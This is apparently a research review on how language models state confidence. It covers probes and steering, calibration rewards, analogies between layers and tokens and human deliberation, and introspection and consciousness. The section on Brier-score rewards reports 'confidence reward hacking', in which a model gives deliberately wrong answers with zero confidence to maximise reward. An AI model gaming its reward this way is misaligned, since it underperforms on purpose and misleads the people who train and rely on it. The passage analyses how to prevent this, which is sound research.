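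The two probes also used nearly perpendicular directions in activation space (a cosine of −0.01), which Kumaran interprets as a separation between commitment and truth. This is unsurprising because Gemma 4 withheld right and wrong answers at almost the same rate. Its decisions separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.51, so a signal that tracks those decisions can't closely track correctness. Imprecisely estimated directions also tend to be nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

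The probe for the decision reached only 0.68 at the last token of the question, before the model had received the four options. This suggests that most of the signal forms later, but the improvement could come from reading the options, from having an answer, or from both. A probe placed after the options but before the answer would help distinguish these explanations.

Kumaran used steering to test whether Gemma 4 uses the signal. The experiment took the direction that separated high from low stated confidence, removed the part it shared with the corresponding direction for log-probabilities, and added the rest to the activations as the model decided whether to release an answer. Steering towards low confidence made the model withhold more answers, but steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already released about 85% of its answers. Adding the log-probability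 direction, with the shared part removed, also changed the decision. Both kinds of information can therefore influence commitment, which is consistent with both the readiness and the misjudgement explanations.

### Reasoning models have a weaker reference signal

The four reasoning models were Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B with its reasoning switched on. They also answered two harder question sets, one of them the free-form Humanity's Last Exam. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16.

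Removing the evidence is much harder for these models. By the time a model has finished reasoning, it often gives its chosen option a probability near 1, so the final token's probability indicates little about its earlier uncertainty. Kumaran therefore interrupted the reasoning 95% of the way through, or at its end for one question set, and asked for the current answer. For free-form questions, he instead used a calibrated score from the generated answer. Log-probabilities were available for seven combinations of model and question set, and they predicted correctness less well than stated confidence in four. For Qwen on MMLU-Pro, the AUROC was 0.54 for log-probabilities and 0.70 for stated confidence.

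After Kumaran controlled for the log-probabilities and the actual correctness of the answer, stated confidence kept a median of 87% of its power to predict whether a model would withhold its answer. But the log-probabilities measured the evidence poorly, so controlling for them could not remove much of its influence. The models also had the same written reasoning in context when they rated an answer and when they decided whether to release it. A phrase such as "I'm not certain" in that reasoning could lower the rating and lead the model to withhold the answer without any hidden commitment signal. For reasoning models, the case that confidence tracks commitment therefore rests mostly on the gap, which an honest estimate of correctness would also produce.

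### Is it still a self-evaluation?

Earlier experiments on Gemma 3 found that a signal at the post-answer token helps produce the stated confidence rating, and this signal was interpreted as an evaluation of the answer. The new results don't change the evidence about where and when the signal forms, but they refine the account of what it measures. Kumaran still describes it as a self-evaluation, but one that tracks what the model will do with the answer more than whether the answer is right.

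This makes the second-order account less reassuring. If a rater has good evidence of her own, her confidence should help predict correctness beyond what the first signal provides, but stated confidence barely did so here. Fleming and Daw's model can accommodate that result if the rater's own impression is very noisy, or if she relies on cues such as how fluent an answer seems.

The type of question may matter too. Gemma 3's ratings had an AUROC of 0.71 on open trivia in the earlier work but only 0.56 on SimpleQA's multiple-choice questions. In about three quarters of its SimpleQA errors, the model chose the option that the researchers had written to resemble the right answer. Ratings may track correctness better when the typical error is less plausible.

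### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Kumaran suggests that current training may reward signals that regulate caution and style without tying those signals to correctness, though his experiments don't test this. A natural remedy is to train models on their own record of right and wrong answers. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examines what models learn from such training.

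Researchers trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic, and held back whole topics for testing. A linear probe trained together with each model made the prediction before the model answered, so the prediction is neither post-decision nor stated confidence. The target was the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. The models' stated predictions before training had a correlation of 0.04 with this target, while the probe's predictions after training had a correlation of 0.73 on the held-back topics.

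That average combines two different signals. One is accuracy itself. The other is output consistency, which measures how strongly a model concentrates its probability on a few options:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when a single option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives one of four options 90% and divides the rest equally. Its consistency is 0.69 whichever option gets the 90%. Its accuracy on the question is 0.90 if that option is right and 0.03 if it is wrong.

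On arithmetic, where the held-back problems closely resembled the training problems, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions of its own accuracy correlated almost perfectly with its actual accuracy (0.99). On held-back medical topics, its predictions correlated more strongly with how consistently it chose the same answer (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). The model predicted high accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for guessing, although its actual accuracy was often lower.

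Yax and colleagues trained models on arithmetic and found that the models' predictions switched from tracking accuracy to tracking consistency when the models were tested on science or medicine. The less a question resembled the training data, the more the predictions tracked consistency. The models learned to track consistency early in training. They learned their accuracy on particular kinds of question later, and this did not carry over to other kinds. Yax and colleagues compare this later knowledge to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model's results.

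The probe did more than copy the output probabilities from the network's last layer. When Yax and colleagues retrained the models with the probe halfway through the network, its predictions still tracked consistency but lost most of their advantage in tracking accuracy on arithmetic. The models were small and answered without reasoning, so larger ones may behave differently.

These results also make it harder to use log-probability confidence as evidence about the truth. The probability a model assigns to its chosen option is close to a measure of consistency, and it is also high when the model consistently gives a wrong answer. Kumaran is therefore comparing two internal signals, one of which happens to track correctness better on his questions.

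### Teaching consistency, or rewarding honesty

In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained models to state confidence based on the consistency of their answers. They sampled several answers to each question, measured how often the answers agreed, and set the target confidence using the model's actual accuracy at each level of agreement. For GPT-4.1-mini on school maths, the AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and the expected calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04. The model's accuracy hardly changed, so the higher AUROC doesn't come from an easier task.

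Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train reasoning models, works through a reward. The standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that nothing in this reward pushes down the confidence of a wrong answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty based on the Brier score:

$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

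where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and its value is then

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This rises with p, so the model does best by giving its most accurate answer and an honest rating.

The correctness term is essential because the Brier penalty alone rewards deliberately wrong answers. Under that penalty, an honest attempt at a question with a 40% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0, the maximum. Even with the correctness term, doubling the weight of the penalty brings the problem back, because the honest attempt then has an expected reward of −0.08. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*,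 call this behaviour confidence reward hacking and report that it arises on practical datasets when the reward permits it. To prevent it, the expected reward for an honest rating must never fall as the chance of being right rises. A correctness reward combined with an ordinary logarithmic penalty fails this condition. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by using stated confidence in the reasoning as well as in the answer.

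### Do the gains reach new subjects and confident errors?

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, then tested it on six other datasets that covered trivia, science, maths and common sense.

| Model or measure | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other sets: AUROC | Other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
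| Before training | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same model, answer's token probabilities | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Rewarded for correctness and calibration | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA was about the same whether the reward covered only correctness (63.0%) or also calibration (62.1%). Metacognitive sensitivity carried over to new subjects almost completely, while calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21. This is better for a user than the reverse, since calibration is easier to repair than sensitivity. However, sensitivity carried over less well for a model trained on maths, whose AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.60 on other subjects.

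Training on consistency also partly transferred. After training on general knowledge, maths and trivia, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC on medical questions rose from 0.71 to 0.75, and its calibration error fell from 0.23 to 0.18. But Steyvers and colleagues found no transfer between rating single answers and choosing which of two questions the model was more likely to get right. Training on both tasks together worked better. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* did find that training Llama 3.1 8B to choose whether to answer or delegate transferred to stating confidence. But it compared stated confidence with the model's uncertainty over the answer options, so the transfer may have been in reporting consistency.

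Confident errors are a harder test of whether stated confidence tracks correctness. Penalizing them during training can teach a model which kinds of question it gets wrong, but Yax and colleagues found that this sort of knowledge does not transfer far beyond the training data. After consistency training, GPT-4.1-mini separated right from wrong answers better on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions (0.73, up from 0.67). Its calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.18, but that change was not statistically significant. Damani and colleagues found that on unfamiliar subjects even their calibrated model could give high confidence to several mutually contradictory answers to the same question.

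Yax and colleagues suggest that highly consistent errors may be undetectable from internal signals, because a false belief can produce the same signal as a true one. It is less clear that this limit applies to a model that can redo a calculation or consult a source.

Average scores can hide this weakness, because questions on which a model's answers vary are enough to raise the average. A sharper test would use only questions from unfamiliar subjects that the model answers the same way every time, some always correctly and others always incorrectly. Both groups would have identical consistency, so a confidence rating that still separated them would have to depend on something else.

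## Where the comparison between brains and transformers fails

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time fits badly with theories borrowed from neuroscience. In those theories, errors usually come from noise in the evidence, and a fresh sample would probably lead to the right choice. The theories also assume that evidence arrives over time, that a choice happens at some moment, that an evaluation can use partly different information, and that a confidence report expresses an internal estimate. Each assumption has a rough counterpart in a transformer, but the differences affect how to interpret the experiments.

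### Layers in place of time

A person watching moving dots keeps receiving new evidence, whereas a transformer has the whole question before it starts to answer. Only the amount of information it has extracted from the question can grow. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the layers are one possible counterpart to time in the dot task.

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, tested this idea on 18 language models and two vision models. They used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to an earlier layer and so gives the answer the network would produce if it stopped there. For a question such as the capital of Illinois, they followed the log-odds of the right answer (Springfield) against a tempting wrong one (Chicago):

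$$\Delta_\ell = \ln P_\ell(\text{right}) - \ln P_\ell(\text{tempting})$$

If this value is below zero at some layer, the network favours the wrong city there. The change-of-mind measure is how far the value then rises from its lowest point, counting only the rise up to zero. A low of −3 followed by a final value of 2 therefore scores 3.

OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized model, favoured the tempting but wrong city in its middle layers and the right one in its final layers. GPT-2 favoured the wrong city throughout, and Llama 3.1 405B favoured the right one. Adding measures from across the layers to the final probabilities often improved predictions of people's accuracy and response times on the same questions. These measures also helped predict how often people pressed the backspace key.

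That is good evidence that similar questions are hard for both, but weaker evidence that layers work like time. The swings all happen before the model answers, so they can't represent a change of mind after a decision. The number of layers is also fixed, whereas a drift diffusion observer takes longer over hard trials. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) reports that the ranking of multiple-choice options stops changing after a particular layer (layer 25 in a Qwen model) and that this layer is the same across datasets, which is more like a deadline than a bound on evidence. But averaging rankings over a whole dataset could hide differences between questions, and Hu and colleagues found that models generally settled on the right answer in later layers when there was a tempting alternative. The cutoff in *The Hard Decision Layer* was also sharper when the options had letters or ordinary numerals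 as labels than when they had Roman numerals, so the layer may partly mark where the network converts its choice into a label.

### Tokens in place of time

Later tokens are a better candidate for post-decision processing, because each one triggers another pass through the network and there can be any number of them. But the post-decisional account also requires a running total of the evidence.

Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, checked for one with a very simple task. They gave seven models one letter per conversational turn and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. A typical sequence had 40 letters, with a split of about 22 to 18. The ideal method is to keep a count that goes up by one for the first target and down by one for the second, which is the drift diffusion total without the noise. Every letter then has the same influence on the answer.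 The researchers estimated the actual influence w of each position i by fitting

$$y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

where y is the model's final preference for the first target and x is 1, −1 or 0 depending on the letter.

When the models answered directly, the last few letters had far more influence than the rest, and the probabilities the models gave usually scored worse than a constant 50:50 would have. When the models reasoned first, all the letters had almost equal influence. In the reasoning traces that Xue and colleagues inspected, the models went back through the letters and counted them in writing.

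So a transformer doesn't automatically accumulate evidence from one token to the next, although it can write out a total. Xue and colleagues did not probe the activations for a hidden count, and the models may have kept one without using it in their direct answers. The researchers cite work on a production model that tracks a running count of characters to decide where to break lines. The models they tested were also fairly small, using at most 12 billion parameters per token.

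When the dots vanish, a person has only a noisy memory of them, whereas a transformer can reread every letter exactly. In Fleming and Daw's formal account, the rater treats the actor's answer as evidence because the rater can't see the signal behind it. The answer is less useful as evidence to a network that can recover the original signal.

### Reasoning in place of deliberation

A written chain of reasoning looks most like extended thought. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut these chains after each sentence, forced the model to answer, and recorded its confidence. They tested three models on maths, logic and science problems, and kept only the chains in which reasoning made a clear difference.

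The models' confidence usually jumped in one step. For gpt-oss-20b on maths problems, the largest increase from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The model often wrote much more after the jump, including sentences that questioned or rechecked the answer, but its confidence stayed high. The jump often came after only 13% to 23% of the tokens in Gemma 4 26B, and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b.

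A jump in probability is weaker evidence against the accumulation models than it seems. Suppose three successive sentences each add 4 to the log-odds of an answer, raising them from −6 to −2, 2 and 6. The probability then rises from 0.002 to 0.12, 0.88 and 0.998, so the middle increase is 6.5 times either of the others even though each sentence contributed the same amount of evidence. Plotting log-odds would show whether the accumulation itself is abrupt.

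The claim that the later text has almost no effect also needs qualifying. When the researchers altered 20% of the numbers before the jump, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered numbers after it. But in the first case they also deleted everything after the jump, while in the second the model could still rely on the intact text before it. When they altered half of the later numbers, 28% of the answers changed, so errors in the later text can affect the answer even if the correct text adds nothing.

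*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) puts the moment of commitment later. On four-digit and six-digit problems, the answer a model gives when interrupted usually becomes stably correct only near the end. The paper warns against relying on probes here, because a probe may find the eventual answer in the activations while the model would still print a different one. Both studies interrupted the model and asked for its answer, so their results probably differ because the tasks differed or because the second study used a stricter criterion, which required the answer to stay correct at every later point.

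Extra tokens can also raise confidence without adding evidence. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a vision-language model answered 200 visual maths questions over several rounds, with its earlier reasoning and answers still in the context. After one round, the probability of its answer was close to 1, but its accuracy had not improved. An accumulator would do this if it counted its own total as new evidence. Starting from log-odds of 1 (73%), it would reach 2 (88%) and then 3 (95%) without any new evidence. Xue and colleagues saw something similar when models played ten counting games in a row, with feedback after each one on whether they had been right. The models' choices became more concentrated on one option, while the probability they gave to the correct option fell.

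### What plays the part of noise

A transformer computes the same logits every time it gets the same input, so Kumaran and colleagues used different stimuli of equal difficulty to get variation. Four models judged which of two patches had more contrast, which of two circles was larger and whether a shape was round. Among stimuli of equal difficulty, the models were right more often when the difference between the logits was larger. With one exception, this difference also followed the folded X-pattern. The same was true when two of the models compared the populations of cities, a memory task in which Qwen 2.5 7B was right only 62% of the time.

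Irrelevant variation between stimuli can therefore have the same statistical effect as noise. But d' and meta-d' then depend on the set of questions as well as on the model. Moving the circles around more, for example, might lower d' without changing the network.

A person with a d' of 1 who sees the same faint stimulus twice, with independent noise each time, can average the two impressions and reach a d' of 1.41. A model that runs twice on the same input computes the same evidence both times, so its d' remains 1 and any error recurs.

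Random sampling of tokens restores only some of the variation that noise produces in a brain. If the model answers with a single token, the randomness enters after the evidence has been computed, like a slip of the finger. If it reasons first, different samples can lead to different evidence, which is closer to the noise in a brain. Yet the samples are far from independent, and mostly repeat the same mistaken ideas. Scalena and colleagues compared the wrong or provisional answers that gpt-oss-20b was confident in during several chains of reasoning on the same maths problem. The number of these answers that two chains shared, divided by the number that appeared in either, had a median of 0.71.

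### Answers with no moment of choice

Every model of confidence can use a button press to separate what happens before a decision from what happens after it, but a paragraph has no such dividing point. Each token is a small choice that, unlike a button press, becomes part of the input for the next one. If every token in a 50-token answer has a probability of 0.98, the whole string has a probability of only 36%. That figure is a poor measure of whether the answer is right, because much of the remaining 64% may belong to other wordings of the same claim.

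When a model writes a paragraph, it can be unclear what counts as a correct answer. Suppose the paragraph makes ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is about 60%, so the model could reasonably report either 60% or 95% confidence, depending on whether the question is taken to be about the whole paragraph or a single claim. Researchers must therefore decide what counts as one answer before they can compute type 2 measures such as the AUROC.

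Kumaran notes that in reasoning models, uncertainty is spread over the whole chain of reasoning, so he interrupted the reasoning to measure it. Kumaran and colleagues did the same with Gemini Flash 3, stopping it 90% of the way through and asking for an answer. Accuracy was about the same as after the full chain, so the method is reasonable, but the experimenter chose the moment of decision.

### One set of weights

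The second-order account requires an evaluation whose errors differ from those of the choice, but a language model uses the same weights to answer and to evaluate. If it has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will confirm that mistake when it checks its answer.

This is a difference of degree, however, because Fleming and Daw's actor and rater also share a brain, and their model only requires the correlation between the two signals to be below 1. The patching experiments on Gemma suggest that the same weights can produce different signals at different tokens.

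Using a second model as the rater has limited benefit. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared three models of similar size from different developers: Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. On about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, two models were either both right or both wrong. If their errors were independent, two models would agree this way on 80% of questions only if each were right about 89% of the time, or wrong that often. Models trained on similar text seem to fail on many of the same questions, even though their weights are separate.

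### A borrowed vocabulary

A language model learns phrases like "I'm not sure" from text in which people describe their own states. A child also learns the phrase from other people, but she has a state of her own to attach it to. Later training rewards some of the model's responses over others, and if raters prefer a confident or modest tone, the model can learn that tone even if it is unrelated to the model's accuracy. The model's confidence rating may therefore reflect what a person would typically say about such an answer.

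Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a different kind of self-report in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They asked four models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to write a sentence and then judge whether their sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, was high or low. The models almost always said the temperature was high after writing a "crazy" sentence, and they said it was low after a factual one, whatever the actual setting.

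The test is harder than it may appear because the temperature is a setting of the program that picks the tokens and is not part of the network's input. A model could in principle infer it from printed tokens to which it had assigned low probability, but the models showed no sign of doing so. The evidence for stated confidence is stronger, since steering and patching have changed it while the text stayed the same, but wording still influences it.

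### Does the mechanism matter?

One reply to all these objections is that the neuroscience models describe a computation, and different machinery can carry out the same computation. Kumaran and colleagues make this argument about the logit difference. They claim that it behaves like a quantity from which one could calculate the probability of being right, but they don't think a transformer contains a noisy observer.

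The reply works well for simple tasks. When Qwen 2.5 7B could withhold its judgements of contrast, it withheld those with small logit differences, and accuracy rose from 92.2% overall to 99.95% on the answers it released. It released only 12% of them, although the prompt told it to withhold only those with less than a 60% chance of being right. But the argument depends on a theory of how evidence leads to answers in the task, and no such theory exists for most tasks. On questions about blurred scenes of coloured objects, the logit difference still helped to predict correctness, but it did not fall for wrong answers as the images got clearer. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that this result neither supports nor refutes their account, because they don't know what pattern to expect.

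The experiments also don't show whether the logit difference is a probability or only the raw strength of the evidence, because they did not vary the evidence's reliability separately from its strength. If the evidence became less reliable, answers with a probability of 80% should still be right 80% of the time, but answers with the same raw strength of evidence would be right less often than before.

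Nor does the reply settle the dispute between the post-decisional and second-order accounts, which is partly a question about what happens inside the system.

A theory of post-decision confidence may be easier to test in language models than in people, even if it describes transformers poorly. Researchers can delete a model's record of its own choice, as in the advice experiments, and can start two runs from exactly the same state. Xue and colleagues compared a direct answer with a reasoned one after an identical conversation, and Scalena and colleagues restarted the same chain of thought from every sentence. In a person, the first measurement would affect the second.

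### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

If a model's confidence comes from introspection, it should draw on information about the model that outsiders don't have. In an example from Song and colleagues, an experimenter takes a sleeping patient's temperature, then wakes him and shows him the thermometer. The patient can correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else in the room. Song and colleagues therefore define introspection in AI as a process that gives information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

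The usual test compares a model's predictions about itself with predictions about it from another model given the same information. In the temperature experiment, models judged their own sentences no more accurately than other models judged them, and none did better than chance.

For confidence, the relevant prediction is whether an answer will be right. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's success on multiple-choice knowledge questions. When the predictor could see the answer, Qwen predicted even Llama's success better than Llama did, because it knew more of the answers. Without the answer, the two predicted Llama's success about equally well (77.6% accuracy for Llama, 78.2% for Qwen). But Llama gets 78.3% of these questions right, so predicting success every time would score about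 the same. These two figures are therefore weak evidence that models lack self-knowledge, though Xiao and colleagues report similar results in other settings.

Qwen3 8B, a small model, was trained on the records of eight models and predicted which answers were right better than predictors trained on one model's record alone. Its AUROC for Llama 3 70B's answers was 0.265 higher than that of Llama's own confidence. A predictor trained on such records can therefore be a better guide to which answers to check than the model's own confidence.

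Ashuach and colleagues argue that such comparisons hide self-knowledge. Because models tend to fail on the same questions, signs that one model will fail also predict another's failure. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations on the question or another model's, and compared the probes only on questions that exactly one of the two models got right. On factual questions, the probes that used a model's own activations did better by about 5% in all nine comparisons, but in maths they had no advantage.

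Selecting the questions on which the two models disagree exaggerates this effect, because if a probe has learned to treat signs of the other model's success as signs of this one's, it will be systematically wrong on those questions. But the gap would not appear unless the activations held something specific to each model, so the basic conclusion still holds. It makes sense that the advantage is limited to facts, since whether a model has stored a fact depends on its training, while any observer can see how difficult a calculation is. The result doesn't establish that the model can report this information, because the probes were separate classifiers.

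### Privilege or family resemblance?

Some of the best results in favour of privileged access concern other kinds of self-knowledge. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to take a direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and describe the text that activates it. The first score below measures how well the descriptions matched reference descriptions, and the second measures how well they predicted when whole activation patterns would appear in new text. Both are out of 100.

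| Explainer | New directions | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the model itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Llama 3.1 8B explained its own activations better than a model almost nine times its size did. But two closely related models did about as well on new directions, and one matched it on whole activations. The larger model scored only 12.6 on whole activations until the researchers trained a layer to translate the small model's activations into the larger model's format. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from using the same internal format as the model being explained, which is not quite self-knowledge.

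The same doubt applies to an earlier result by Binder and colleagues, who found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did better than other models trained to predict that model's behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the objection that models are simply better at predicting similar models, and that every model is most similar to itself. It concludes that a model has privileged access to the abstractions it has learned, but that these experiments don't show that it is aware of its own processing.

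More recent tests have not resolved the matter. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers or each other's. Training greatly improved their predictions, but each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that training can make a model's self-reports depend on the internal signal they describe. This addresses a separate worry that self-reports might be accurate for reasons unrelated to that signal. The paper leaves open whether models have privileged access without such training.

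### Noticing an inserted concept

A different experiment creates an internal state that someone reading only the prompt could not detect. Researchers add the direction for a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected about 20% of the inserted concepts, with almost no false alarms when nothing had been inserted.

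Later work suggests that the models often detect a disturbance without being able to identify it, and may name the wrong concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found this in two large open models, where correct names also tended to come later in the response than wrong ones.

A general signal that something is off could be useful for confidence, since it would be enough to recognize a mistake before knowing the right answer, as people sometimes do. But a model that detects a direction inserted into its activations could easily miss an ordinary false belief, because the insertion is an abnormal disturbance, while the false belief may leave nothing unusual to detect.

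### Why confidence does not settle consciousness

Confidence signals have their strongest connection to consciousness under higher-order theories. According to the content-agnostic study, introspective access may be sufficient for conscious experience under one such theory, David Rosenthal's. The argument is that a model that represents its own states may meet the theory's condition for conscious experience.

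Higher-order theories of consciousness require a system to represent itself as being in a certain state, and a confidence signal can exist without such a representation. In the first-order account, confidence is just the distance between the evidence and zero. That distance measures evidence about the dots, or the capital of Illinois, and doesn't represent the system as experiencing them. Even a second-order evaluation may represent only that an answer is probably wrong. A probe that predicts correctness therefore doesn't test for the self-representation that higher-order theories require. Webb and colleagues trained small image classifiers that, after simulated damage, showed the same split between accuracy and confidence as people with blindsight, yet few people would conclude that the classifiers had been conscious before the damage.

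Other theories give confidence a smaller role. Global workspace theory ties consciousness to information that becomes available to many processes at once. If the signal at the post-answer token influences ratings, corrections and decisions to withhold an answer, that might be weak evidence of such sharing, but the theory also requires many contents to compete for a limited space. Recurrent processing theory ties consciousness to feedback within the system that processes the stimulus. A transformer has no such feedback within a single pass, and it is debatable whether feeding each printed token back in as input counts. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical causal structure of the hardware, so two machines could run the same program and report the same confidence, yet differ in whether they are conscious.

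The inference also fails in the other direction. Poor metacognitive sensitivity in a model would not be evidence that it lacks experience, because a person can have a vivid experience and no idea whether her judgement about it is right.
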